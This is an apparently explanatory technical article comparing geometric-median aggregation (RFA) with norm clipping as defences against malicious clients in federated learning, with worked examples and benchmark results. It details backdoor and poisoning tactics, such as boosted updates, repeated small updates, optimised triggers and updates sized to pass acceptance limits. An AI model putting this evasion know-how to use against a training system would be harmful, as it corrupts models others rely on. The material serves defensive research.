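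The case for using three passes rests on experiments. RFA's convergence theorem bounds how far the weighted sum of distances can exceed its minimum after $R$ passes, but the bound is loose. In the four-point example, the bound after three passes is 6.9, while the actual excess is 0.035.

They also tested a single pass that starts from zero. If the vectors are updates, zero is the current global model, and each client's weight is $\alpha_k$ divided by the length of its update. The result is the average of the updates' directions multiplied by the harmonic mean of their lengths, which short updates dominate.

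The starting point affects the result when the server stops early. Suppose the malicious vector is at (200, 200) and the server again starts from the mean, now (50.75, 51.5). After three passes, the guess is about (3.5, 4.8), while the exact median is still (2, 2). A more distant vector would leave a larger error, so stopping early gives the attacker a little more influence than it would have over the exact median.

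Starting from the current global model, as Huang and colleagues do, avoids this because no client can shift that point during the round. But the guess can stay near that point if a client returns the global model unchanged, perhaps because its training failed. If the four vectors are updates, that client's vector is (0, 0), the same as the first guess. With $\nu$ at 0.000001, the client gets almost all the weight. After three passes the guess is still within 0.00002 of (0, 0), so the round barely changes the global model. A larger $\nu$ would help. With $\nu = 1$, the first pass already reaches (1.11, 1.11).

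### Models or updates

The definition of RFA uses the clients' models, while clipping uses their updates. For the geometric median the choice makes no difference. Switching from models to updates shifts every point by the same vector, the global model $w_t$. All distances between points stay the same, and the median shifts by that vector too:

$$\mathrm{GM}(w_t + \Delta_1, \dots, w_t + \Delta_m) = w_t + \mathrm{GM}(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m)$$

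The same is true of every pass of the algorithm, provided that the starting guess also shifts. This condition matters for the single-pass version, because starting from zero means starting from the current global model if the vectors are updates, but from a model with all parameters at zero if the vectors are models.

### The robustness guarantee

Suppose attackers control clients with total weight $\theta$, which is less than 1/2. Choose any reference point $c$, for example the current global model, and let $r$ be the largest distance from $c$ to an honest client's vector. The exact geometric median $v$ then satisfies

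$$\|v - c\| \le \frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}\; r$$

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let $d$ be the distance from $c$ to $v$. Moving from $c$ to $v$ reduces the distance to each malicious vector by at most $d$, so the malicious clients' part of the weighted sum of distances falls by at most $\theta d$. Each honest vector is at most $r$ from $c$ and therefore at least $d - r$ from $v$, so the honest part rises by at least $(1-\theta)(d - 2r)$. Since $v$ minimises the sum, the rise cannot exceed the fall. This gives $(1-\theta)(d-2r) \le \theta d$, which rearranges to the bound.

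The factor is 2.25 if attackers hold 10% of the weight and 3.5 if they hold 30%, and it grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 1/2. The bound does not depend on the malicious vectors' positions, so attackers cannot exceed it by sending enormous vectors. The geometric median therefore has a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible, meaning that attackers need at least half of the weight to move it arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of 0 because a single client can move it arbitrarily far.

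The balance of pulls gives a tighter factor. If $v$ were far from $c$, the honest clients would all pull it in nearly the same direction, back towards $c$, and the malicious clients could not hold it there with less than half of the weight. Working out the angles gives a factor of $(1-\theta)/\sqrt{1-2\theta}$, which is 1.006 when malicious clients have 10% of the weight and 1.11 when they have 30%. With few attackers, the exact median can therefore lie only slightly outside the smallest ball around $c$ that contains all the honest vectors.

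Both bounds rule out only models far from all the honest ones. They still allow many harmful models nearby, which may include ones with a working backdoor. In the handwriting test of Sun and colleagues, most honest updates were shorter than 2. If all of them had been, even the tighter factor would have allowed the global model to move by about 2 in a round. The backdoor in that test survived even when clipping limited the attacker's contribution to 0.17 per round.

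The guarantee also depends on the malicious clients' share of the weight, not on their number. In one RFA experiment, each client is a character from a Shakespeare play. The largest client has 70,600 training examples, while the median client has 1,170. With about 31 clients per round, the largest would hold roughly 40% of the weight in a typical round that it joined. If it were malicious, the first factor would be 6, though weighting clients equally would remove this advantage.

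### What the convergence theorem assumes

The guarantee covers a single round. Pillutla and colleagues also prove that training with RFA converges over many rounds, but only for least-squares fitting, in which the model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features and the loss is the squared error. A neural network fits this description only if all its layers except the last stay fixed. The theorem also requires equal weights and a version of local training that averages the later steps.

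The first convergence proof for RFA assumed identically distributed data, where all honest clients have the same best model. The 2022 version lets the clients' data differ, which adds an error term. The squared distance to the best global model halves in each round until it reaches a floor, which depends partly on the square of the largest distance between two honest clients' best models. Some error of this kind is unavoidable when attackers are present, because no method can reliably tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one. However, the term in the theorem remains even when there are no attackers.

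*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) shows that existing robust rules can fail to converge on heterogeneous data even when every client is honest, and proposes averaging the vectors in small groups before applying RFA or another rule. In *FedSECA*, Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) argue that such rules become highly suboptimal when honest clients differ widely, because they treat a large deviation as a sign of malice. The paper also describes these rules as discarding most clients, which is too strong for RFA because it usually lowers a distant client's weight without removing it.

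The number of clients per round also matters, since a small random sample may contain too many attackers. If a quarter of all clients are malicious and training lasts 1,000 rounds, the theorem requires 256 clients per round to keep the malicious share at or below 40% in every round with 99% probability. In an experiment with a quarter of the weight corrupted, some runs with 10 or 50 clients per round diverged. With 10 equally weighted clients, the corrupted ones would make up at least half the sample in about 8% of rounds.

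Zuo, Yan and colleagues analyse another algorithm based on the geometric median in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (2024). Their analysis extends the theory to a setting closer to practice, with heterogeneous data and the non-convex losses that neural networks have.

### The original experiments

Pillutla and colleagues compared RFA with FedAvg on three tasks. The first was to recognise handwritten letters and digits from EMNIST, with 1,000 writers as clients, using either a linear model or a small convolutional network. The second was to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, with 628 roles as clients, using a recurrent network. The third was to classify the sentiment of tweets, with 877 users as clients, using a linear model. They tuned the learning rate for FedAvg without corruption and used the same rate for RFA.

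The RFA experiments used two kinds of corrupted clients. Clients with corrupted data trained normally on altered examples: negatives of the images, reversed text, or tweets with the wrong sentiment label. Clients with corrupted updates either added random noise to their results or coordinated their vectors so that the weighted mean became the exact negative of what it would have been. If the coordinating clients hold a quarter of the weight, their vectors must be about seven times as long as the honest average and point the opposite way.

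The EMNIST accuracies show how much the type of corruption matters:

| Model | Corruption | FedAvg | RFA, three passes | RFA, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 64.3% | 62.9% | – |
| Linear | Data, 25% of weight | 41.2% | 52.8% | 51.4% |
| Convolutional | Reversed average, 25% of weight | near 0% | 63.0% | 67.9% |

RFA helped most when the average was reversed. FedAvg collapsed, while RFA kept the convolutional network usable, and results were similar for the Shakespeare model. RFA did better with one pass than with three in this case, so a closer approximation to the median does not always give a better model.

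With corrupted data, RFA was more than ten points ahead on the linear EMNIST model, but the two methods performed about equally on the neural networks for both handwriting and Shakespeare. The updates from corrupted data were probably about as long as ordinary ones, so the geometric median had less to correct than with the reversed averages. The linear result shows that it can still help in such cases. According to the RFA paper, the effect of corrupted data on neural networks is not well understood in general.

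On the tweets, again with corrupted data, RFA did better than norm clipping, the coordinate-wise median, and even a trimmed mean that was given the exact level of corruption. Multi-Krum, which averages the vectors that lie closest to their neighbours, did better than RFA, but like the trimmed mean it needs the level of corruption as an input.

Without corruption, RFA's accuracy was 1.4 points below FedAvg's on the linear EMNIST model and less than half a point below it on Shakespeare and the tweets. The gap disappeared when all clients had identically distributed data. Letting each client keep some personal parameters, which the server does not aggregate, made RFA more robust. With a quarter of the weight corrupted, this raised its accuracy on the linear EMNIST task from 52.8% to 66.4%.

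None of these experiments included a backdoor. The corruptions damaged the model's overall performance, and the only metric was main-task accuracy, so a high score for RFA is not evidence that it prevents backdoors.

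## How far one client can move the model under each rule

RFA's guarantee bounds how far all the clients together can move the model in one round. A defender also needs to know how much of that movement a single client can cause. The figures below give the exact answer for each rule in the ten-client example. They are a worked illustration, not results from a published experiment.

As before, the nine honest updates have length 1, sum to zero and are perpendicular to the backdoor direction. The malicious update has length $D$ instead of 10.

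### One malicious update of any length

Under the mean, the model moves $D/10$ towards the backdoor. Under clipping, it moves $\min(D, M)/10$.

For the exact geometric median, take a point at distance $d$ from the global model in the backdoor direction. Each honest update is $\sqrt{1+d^2}$ away from it, so each honest client pulls back towards the global model with strength $d/\sqrt{1+d^2}$. Their sideways pulls cancel because the honest updates sum to zero. The malicious client pulls forwards with strength 1, however long its update is. The pulls balance when

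$$\frac{9d}{\sqrt{1+d^2}} = 1$$

which gives $81d^2 = 1 + d^2$ and $d = 1/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.11. If $D$ is smaller than that, the honest clients' combined pull at the malicious vector is weaker than 1, and the median is the malicious vector itself.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes the "achievable set", which is all the points to which one participant can move the median. These are the points where the combined pull of the other participants is no stronger than the pull of one participant. In the example, the set extends 0.11 in the backdoor direction, so no malicious vector can move the exact median further that way.

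With $M = 1.5$, the model moves towards the backdoor by these distances:

| Malicious length $D$ | Mean | Clipping | Exact median | Three Weiszfeld passes from the global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The geometric median limits the client's effect on the model most when the boosted update has length 10. At length 0.5, the client can move the model further under the median than under the mean, and at length 0.1 it can move the model ten times as far under the exact median as under the mean. Stopping the median computation after three passes reduces this last movement only slightly.

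A malicious update moves the mean and the median equally far when $D/10 = 1/\sqrt{80}$, so the break-even length $D$ is about 1.12. The break-even length between clipping and the median is the same here, because a threshold of 1.5 leaves an update of 1.12 unchanged. With $n$ clients and honest updates of length $r$, the same calculation gives a cap of $r/\sqrt{n(n-2)}$ for the median and a break-even length of $r\sqrt{n/(n-2)}$. In a round of 30 clients, that length is only 3.5% above $r$. The median therefore cuts a boosted update to roughly the influence an ordinary update has under the mean. It does almost nothing against a malicious update of ordinary length, and it increases the influence of a shorter one.

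Boosting does not help the attacker against the exact median in this example, because an update of length 0.11, a ninth of the honest length, already moves the model as far as any update can. A server that checked only for unusually long updates would not flag it.

### What sets the cap

Clipping caps the movement at $M/10$, where the server chooses the threshold $M$, while the geometric median caps it at $r/\sqrt{80}$, where $r$ depends on the honest clients. The geometric median limits the movement more than clipping at $D = 10$ only because the threshold is 1.5. With any threshold below 1.12, clipping would have the lower cap. For instance, clipping at the median update length would limit the movement to 0.10 and leave every honest update in the example unchanged.

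Heterogeneous data make honest updates differ more from one another, which lets one client move the geometric median further. If the honest updates were three times as long but still cancelled out, the maximum shift would rise from 0.11 to 0.34. Clipping at 1.5 would still limit the attacker's shift to 0.15, but it would also halve every honest update.

A malicious update near the centre also gets more weight when the honest updates are more spread out, because the Weiszfeld weights are largest for the vectors closest to the median. In the original example, a malicious update of length 0.5 has 22% of the weight at the exact median, while one of length 10 has 1.1%. When the honest updates have length 3, the malicious update of length 0.5 has 67%.

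Honest models can be far apart. In *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning*, Kundu, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained models to manage financial portfolios, with data that differed between participants and no attacker. When participants replaced their own models with the shared one, the parameters sometimes jumped sharply, and training collapsed at the same moments. This happened with both RFA and FedAvg, so it is not evidence against the median in particular. It suggests that a cap based on the spread of honest models could be very loose in such a federation.

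In Sun and colleagues' handwriting test, the spread was smaller. If the honest updates had all had length 2 and had been as symmetric as in the ten-client example, one attacker among the 30 clients could have moved the exact median by about 0.07. The clipping threshold that stopped the attack allowed a move of 0.1. However, real honest updates are not this symmetric, so the comparison does not show that RFA would also have stopped the attack.

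### Clipping as part of a Weiszfeld pass

The two defences are closely related. Suppose the server runs one smoothed Weiszfeld pass on the updates, starts from the global model, and sets the smoothing constant $\nu$ to the clipping threshold $M$ instead of a tiny number. Client $k$'s weight is then

$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\max(M, \|\Delta_k\|)} = \frac{\alpha_k c_k}{M}, \qquad c_k = \frac{1}{\max(1, \|\Delta_k\|/M)}$$

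The factor $c_k$ is exactly the one by which clipping shortens the update. The constant $M$ cancels when the server divides by the sum of the weights, so the results are

$$\text{clipping: } \sum_k \alpha_k c_k \Delta_k \qquad\qquad \text{Weiszfeld: } \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k c_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k c_k}$$

The Weiszfeld pass and clipping give the clients the same relative weights, so they move the model in the same direction. They differ only in that the Weiszfeld pass rescales the weights to sum to one. Under clipping, the weights sum to less than one whenever any update exceeds the threshold, so the step is shorter.

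In the original example, where $D = 10$ and $M = 1.5$, the clipping weights sum to 0.915. Rescaling them to sum to 1 increases the movement towards the backdoor from 0.15 to 0.164. If the honest updates have length 3, clipping halves them and the weights sum to only 0.465. Rescaling roughly restores the honest updates' influence but also increases the movement towards the backdoor from 0.15 to 0.32. This is why the median's cap on that movement grows with the spread of the honest updates, while clipping's does not.

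The two rules are also connected through gradient descent on the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. Pillutla and colleagues show that each smoothed Weiszfeld pass is a gradient step on the smoothed sum of distances, which is the Huber loss up to scaling and a constant. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, note that centred clipping also takes gradient steps on this loss. Norm-difference clipping is a single centred-clipping step from the global model.

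Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, repeat the rescaled step until it converges. Their rule approaches the mean as the threshold $T$ grows and the geometric median as $T$ shrinks to zero. Clipping without rescaling instead limits each step to the length of the threshold, so a threshold near zero leaves centred clipping at its starting point, as Gaucher and colleagues point out.

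An intermediate threshold can combine the advantages of the mean and the median. In the original example, setting $T$ to about 1.006 makes the fully converged rule move the model by $D/10$ up to the break-even length and by 0.11 beyond it, which is the lower of the mean's and the median's figures at every length. But the server needs a threshold that matches the honest updates, as it does for clipping. Zhao and colleagues used 1 for a regression task and 0.2 for handwritten digits.

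Gaucher and colleagues choose the threshold from the vectors themselves, given an upper limit $f$ on the number of attackers. In each pass, the server sets the threshold to the $2f$-th largest distance from the current guess to a vector. With $f = 1$, this rule converges to the same result in the ten-client example without the server knowing the honest length.

Its proven worst-case guarantee is also better than the best-known one for the geometric median. With one attacker among ten clients, the error (distance from the average of the honest vectors) is at most 0.53 times the honest spread (their root-mean-square distance from that average), compared with 2.25 times for the geometric median. No rule can guarantee less than 0.35 times. To see why, suppose nine clients send the same vector and one sends a different one. The different vector may be malicious, so the server has to return the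 one the nine agree on. But the attacker may be one of the nine, in which case the server has wrongly ignored an honest client.

All these guarantees concern the whole model's error, not backdoors. Zhao and colleagues likewise tested only attacks meant to damage the model's general performance. Their rule kept its accuracy with 20% and 40% of 500 clients malicious, even under an attack designed against it.

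### Relaxing the assumptions

The example relies on simplifying assumptions. The table shows how the cap on how far a very long malicious update can move the model changes when one assumption is varied at a time. The clipping threshold is 1.5 except in the last row, where it has to be 5.1 to leave the honest updates unclipped.

| Change to the example | Clipping | Exact median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.11 |
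| Honest lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Honest updates evenly spaced in a plane that contains the backdoor direction | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Two coordinated attackers among the ten clients | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Three | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Four | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Honest updates with a shared step of length 5 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

In every row, clipping and the geometric median both limit how far a very long update can move the model, whereas the mean never does. The ranking of the two rules and the exact break-even length differ between rows.

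In this case, the median is more robust when honest updates differ in length, even though their average length is still 1. Honest clients with short updates are close to the centre, so they pull the median back towards the global model as soon as it moves away. Assuming the sideways pulls still cancel, the break-even length falls to about 0.73, so a malicious update of length 1 now has less influence under the median than under the mean.

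The perpendicular backdoor direction matters more. If the honest updates lie partly along that direction, moving the median along it changes the directions of their pulls less, so they resist the move less. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that when the other participants' vectors lie almost on a line, the set of points to which one participant can move the median becomes long and thin, so that participant can have far more influence along the line than across it. They also prove that the possible gain from submitting a false vector, measured as a ratio of distances to the participant's target, has no general upper limit. The proof requires a very precisely placed target, so they expect such strong incentives to be rare in practice.

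One client can move the median a long way when the honest clients form two opposing groups of nearly equal size. Suppose five honest updates are at $-1$ along the backdoor direction and four are at $+1$, so the honest median is $-1$. If the malicious client sends any value of $+1$ or more, every point between $-1$ and $+1$ minimises the sum of distances. The median can therefore move by as much as 2, depending on how the server breaks the tie. In a related example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of honest clients send random values of $-1$ or $+1$ with a true mean of zero, and median-type rules still return one of those two values.

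If coordinated attackers pull in the same direction and hold a share $\theta$ of the weight, they can move the median in the example by at most $\theta/\sqrt{1-2\theta}$. Clipping with a threshold of 1.5 caps the movement at $1.5\theta$, which is lower than the median's cap when there are three or more attackers. If five attackers send the same vector, the exact median can equal that vector, however far away it is, while clipping still limits the movement to 0.75.

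The same formula applies to one client with a large weight, so a client with 40% of the weight has as much influence over the median as four attackers in ten. Zhao and colleagues reduce this advantage by giving clients with more data a lower threshold. They reason that a large dataset should produce a less noisy result, so a large client far from the others is more suspicious than a small one.

The shared step of length 5, from the earlier centred-clipping example, favours the median. The median moves with the shared step, so one client can still shift it by at most 0.11, whereas norm-difference clipping has to let through updates of length 5.1.

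An update's weight in the geometric median depends on how close it is to the honest updates, not on how short it is. A short malicious update no longer gets extra weight in this case, because it is 5 away from the honest centre. To get that weight, it would have to include the shared step, as it might if the attacker also trained on the main task.

The general bound on the median looks much weaker than the cap in the example because it also covers movement caused by honest clients, which is large when their updates share a direction. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proved the tighter of the two bounds given for RFA. For the ten clients here, it allows a movement of 1.006, about nine times the cap of 0.11. The median reaches 1.006 when the honest updates all point in nearly the same direction. They would move it by 0.994 on their own, so the attacker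 adds only 0.012.

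## Tests against one boosted update and against repeated small ones

If real training behaves like the ten-client example, both defences should stop a single-shot attack and do little against a multi-shot one. Dao and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against both defences on the same tasks, so their benchmark tests this prediction.

### The benchmark

The benchmark runs every attack and defence in one framework under the same settings. Dao and colleagues reviewed the official code for several attacks and found bugs that inflated the reported success rates.

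The tests use two image tasks. The first splits the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 clients, each with a different mix of classes, to train ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. The second uses FEMNIST, which contains about 805,000 handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, grouped by writer. The attack starts after the model has converged. On CIFAR-10 this takes 2,000 rounds of plain averaging, after which the model classifies 74% of ordinary test images correctly.

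The attacker controls 10% of the clients, and each malicious client poisons 20 of every 64 training examples. In the multi-shot attack, these clients send unboosted updates whenever the server selects them over 300 rounds. The main measures include the average ASR over the last 30 of those rounds. For multi-shot attacks, they also include the highest ASR in any round and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds the ASR stays above 50% after the attack.

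### One boosted round

The single-shot attack uses a fixed trigger, the same small patch of pixels in every poisoned image. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for plain averaging, the two defences and three other robust rules. Krum, one of these three, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (FedAvg) | 99.4% | 87.6% |
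| Norm-difference clipping | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| RFA | 23.3% | 0.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.8% | 0.7% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 0.6% |

Clipping stopped the attack on both datasets, and RFA stopped it on the handwriting data. On CIFAR-10, RFA cut the attack's success rate by about three quarters, but the backdoor still worked almost one time in four.

One possible reason is that several malicious clients took part in the attack round. Dao and colleagues imply this when they attribute Krum's failure to boosted updates that lie far from the honest ones but close to each other. Coordinated attackers have a disproportionate effect on a geometric median. In the ten-client example, four of them can move it eight times as far as one can, whereas under clipping they can move the aggregate four times as far. Stopping the Weiszfeld algorithm early could also leave some of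 the boost in place.

For the single-shot attack, the benchmark reports only the average over the last 30 rounds. A low average therefore rules out a lasting backdoor, but the backdoor may still have worked for a few rounds after the boosted update arrived.

### Three hundred rounds of ordinary updates

The multi-shot results are much worse. The next table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack, with the backdoor's lifespan in brackets. In the split trigger attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the pattern. The A3FL and IBA attacks optimise the trigger itself.

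| Attack | Dataset | No defence | Clipping | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% (263) | 48.9% (127) | 81.0% (70) |
| Fixed trigger | FEMNIST | 65.2% (48) | 66.9% (51) | 99.4% (156) |
| Split trigger | CIFAR-10 | 37.8% (0) | 9.5% (0) | 61.6% (3) |
| Split trigger | FEMNIST | 0.2% (0) | 0.2% (0) | 0.1% (0) |
| Rare inputs | CIFAR-10 | 46.6% (0) | 46.8% (0) | 54.0% (39) |
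| Rare inputs | FEMNIST | 91.6% (198) | 93.8% (184) | 96.5% (139) |
| A3FL | CIFAR-10 | 96.9% (299) | 90.0% (299) | 99.4% (297) |
| A3FL | FEMNIST | 60.1% (40) | 64.7% (78) | 98.6% (207) |
| IBA | CIFAR-10 | 100.0% (299) | 100.0% (299) | 100.0% (299) |
| IBA | FEMNIST | 97.6% (299) | 98.0% (299) | 99.5% (299) |

Clipping reduced the ASR substantially in only one case, the split trigger on CIFAR-10. On the same dataset, it lowered the ASR by about nine points for the fixed trigger and seven for A3FL. On FEMNIST it never helped, and the ASR was slightly higher with clipping in four of the five attacks. This would be expected if the malicious updates were mostly shorter than the threshold. Clipping would then leave them unchanged and shorten only some unusually long honest updates, which slightly increases the malicious clients' share of the average. The differences are small enough that they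 could also be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with Sun and colleagues' handwriting test, where clipping stopped an attacker who took part in every round. In that test, however, honest training worked directly against the backdoor. No honest client in the benchmark has images with the artificial patch, so honest training corrects the model's response to this fixed trigger only indirectly. The choice of clipping threshold may also contribute to the difference.

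RFA had a higher ASR than plain averaging in eight of the ten rows. The largest increase was for A3FL on FEMNIST, from 60.1% to 98.6%. The two rows with no increase were the split trigger on FEMNIST, which failed under every rule, and IBA on CIFAR-10, which always succeeded.

The lifespans are harder to interpret because they depend on how strong the backdoor is when the attack ends. A backdoor with an ASR of 55% reaches the end of its lifespan after losing only a few points, while one at 99% has to lose half of its success. With the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, clipping cut the lifespan from 263 rounds to 127, but the backdoor was also weaker when the attack ended. A backdoor with an average ASR below 50%, as for the rare inputs on CIFAR-10, can have a lifespan of zero even though the attack often works while it is under way.

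### Triggers that work without poisoning

In A3FL, one malicious client adjusts a small patch until the current model responds to it as the attacker wants, then shares the patch with the other malicious clients. IBA trains a second network that generates a perturbation for each image. Both methods exploit features the model has already learned from honest data.

Dao and colleagues found that such triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. This part of the attack does not depend on a malicious update, so a rule for combining updates cannot prevent it, even by discarding every malicious one. Multi-Krum, which drops the updates furthest from their neighbours, came close to doing that in their tests under IBA. They gave the server the number of malicious updates in each round, and it removed 82% of them, but the ASR was still 100%.

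The IBA rows are therefore of little use for comparing clipping with RFA. The A3FL results on FEMNIST are more informative. The images are small and greyscale, which leaves less room to optimise a trigger, and the attack succeeded only 60% of the time without a defence. Clipping made almost no difference there either.

The rare-input attack follows Wang and colleagues in using real but unusual images instead of an artificial pattern. Honest clients seldom hold similar images. Neither defence reduced the attack success rate on either dataset.

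### Why RFA did worse than no defence

One possible explanation is that the geometric median gives extra weight to updates near the centre. Dao and colleagues argue that median-type rules fail against multi-shot attacks because low poisoning rates make the malicious updates only subtly different from honest ones. If those updates were also closer to the centre than the honest ones, RFA would increase their weight.

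The benchmark's detection results allow a rough test of this explanation. Multi-Krum removed as many updates per round as there were attackers, so its hit rate indicates how often malicious updates were among the most distant. Removing updates at random would give a hit rate somewhat above 10%.

| Attack | Malicious updates removed, CIFAR-10 | Malicious updates removed, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 83.0% | 26.3% |
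| Split trigger | 83.7% | 36.8% |
| Rare inputs | 83.5% | 2.1% |
| A3FL | 84.5% | 13.9% |
| IBA | 81.8% | 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, most malicious updates were further from their neighbours than the honest updates, so RFA should have given them less weight than plain averaging does. Yet the ASR rose for four of the five attacks. On FEMNIST, the malicious updates in the rare-input and IBA attacks were almost never among the most distant, so giving central updates more weight may well have helped the attacker. But those attacks already succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence. The large ASR increases on FEMNIST were for the fixed-trigger and A3FL attacks, where Multi-Krum did about as well as chance or better.

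This evidence is indirect because the distances come from runs defended by Multi-Krum, and the model would have developed differently under RFA. They are also distances to the nearest neighbours, not to the geometric median. Still, central updates seem a poor explanation for the CIFAR-10 results.

A difference in server learning rate is a more promising explanation. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one and leave the detailed settings to their published code. Pillutla and colleagues define RFA without a server learning rate, because the approximate median becomes the new global model. If the benchmark follows that definition and runs plain averaging at 0.1, RFA moves the global model all the way to the median in each round, while averaging moves it only a tenth of the way to the mean.

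In the ten-client example, a malicious update of length 1 would move the model by 0.01 under averaging with a learning rate of 0.1, and by 0.11 under the exact median with a full step. The difference in learning rate accounts for a factor of 10 in this gap, and the median for a factor of 1.12.

A full step also enlarges the honest clients' corrections, so it does not favour the attacker indefinitely, but it lets the backdoor develop sooner. At a rate of 0.1, the attack's 300 rounds amount to only about 30 full steps, and the backdoor may not have reached full strength by the end. In a separate test with plain averaging, Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate increased the fixed trigger's ASR during the attack but made the model lose the backdoor faster afterwards. At 0.1, the backdoor grew more slowly and lasted longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

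The fixed-trigger results on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern closely. FoolsGold, the last rule in the table, gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar to one another.

| Rule | Average ASR, last 30 rounds | Highest ASR | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (FedAvg) | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Norm-difference clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 |
| RFA | 81.0% | 95.9% | 70 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 |
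| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 |

Plain averaging and clipping produced weaker backdoors that lasted a long time. Under the other four rules, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 90% and then fell quickly. The ASR peaked higher with RFA than with plain averaging, but dropped below 50% in about a quarter of the time. FoolsGold does not favour central updates, but its backdoor behaved much like RFA's. If all four rules take a full step, that would explain the similarity.

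A difference in learning rate might also help explain the single-shot results on CIFAR-10. With a threshold of 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, clipping would limit how far one boosted update can move the ten-client model to 0.015, about a seventh of what the exact median allows with a full step.

On FEMNIST, the fixed-trigger backdoor lasted 156 rounds under RFA and 48 under plain averaging. But its attack success rate (ASR) also started higher under RFA, at 99% compared with 65%, so these lifespans are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. The coordinate-wise median lowered the ASR to 26.4%, so taking a full step does not raise the ASR under every aggregation rule.

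The benchmark is good evidence that RFA, in the configuration tested, does not stop repeated small updates, but much weaker evidence that replacing the mean with a geometric median makes a backdoor stronger. Testing the second claim would require running RFA and plain averaging at the same server learning rate.

### A boosted and an unboosted backdoor in the same system

*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) compares the same backdoor with and without a boost. The system trains a detector for attacks on oilfield computer networks. Ten simulated sites hold different mixes of public network-traffic data and train a small neural network (2,319 parameters) to distinguish normal traffic from 14 kinds of attack. Training lasts 30 rounds, and the results are averages over ten runs.

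Two servers check the updates together without either one seeing an individual update. They also hold 1,500 clean examples, on which they train in each round to produce a reference update. They accept a site's update if it passes two tests:

- Its length is at most 3.5 times the length of the reference update.
- Its direction is no more than about 107 degrees from that of the reference update.

The servers reject an update that fails either test. They can also clip each accepted update to the length of the reference. The length limit and the clipping threshold both adapt to the stage of training, because the reference update gets shorter as the model converges.

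Aljumaily and colleagues chose the limit of 3.5 times the length of the reference from the first six rounds of a run without attackers. The median honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference and the longest was 2.07 times as long, so the limit is loose. With a tighter limit of 1.5, the servers rejected 43.5% of honest updates and accepted only a third of the updates from the third of sites with the most unusual data.

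In the backdoor tests, two of the ten sites trained the detector to classify attack traffic as normal if it carried a trigger. Both sites took part in every round. The ASR is the share of attack traffic with the trigger that the finished detector classified as normal.

| Rule | Unboosted backdoor | Backdoor boosted threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests only | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Acceptance tests and clipping | 99.3% | 4.8% |
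| Trimmed mean | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 40.1% | 0.4% |

The unboosted backdoor succeeded completely despite the acceptance tests, as it did under plain averaging. The malicious updates were small and pointed in roughly the same direction as the reference, so they passed the tests. Clipping made almost no difference, and adding noise to the clipped updates did not help.

Boosting by three kept at least some of the updates under the length limit, but full model replacement would have taken a factor of about five from each of two sites out of ten. A malicious update passes after a threefold boost if its original length is at most 3.5/3, or 1.17, times that of the reference. The median honest update in the early rounds was 1.22 times the reference length, so a backdoor update slightly shorter than usual would pass.

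Aljumaily and colleagues credit clipping alone with removing the boosted backdoor. That cannot be the whole explanation, because clipping a boosted update never leaves it shorter than clipping the same update unboosted. Suppose a malicious update is 1.1 times as long as the reference. Without a boost, the servers accept it and clip it to 1. Boosting it threefold raises its length to 3.3, but the servers still accept it and clip it to 1, so the two attacks have the same effect in that round. If the original length is 1.3 instead, the servers still clip the unboosted update to 1, but they reject the boosted one, which has length 3.9.

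The servers therefore probably rejected many of the boosted updates for exceeding the length limit, although the paper does not report how many. If so, the few that passed were enough for an ASR of 87.2% without clipping, because each had three times the normal influence. With clipping, each had no more influence than an ordinary update, and they arrived too seldom to maintain the backdoor. An attacker who did not boost avoided rejection under the length limit and lost little influence to clipping.

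The length limit on its own showed the same contrast against two attacks meant to ruin the detector's general performance. Performance was measured by macro-F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that gives every traffic class equal weight. When two sites sent reversed updates at four times their normal length, plain averaging scored 0.091 and the length limit kept the score at 0.691. When two sites sent harmful updates designed to stay within the limit, at 95% of the permitted length, the limit barely helped, scoring 0.398 against 0.393 for plain averaging.

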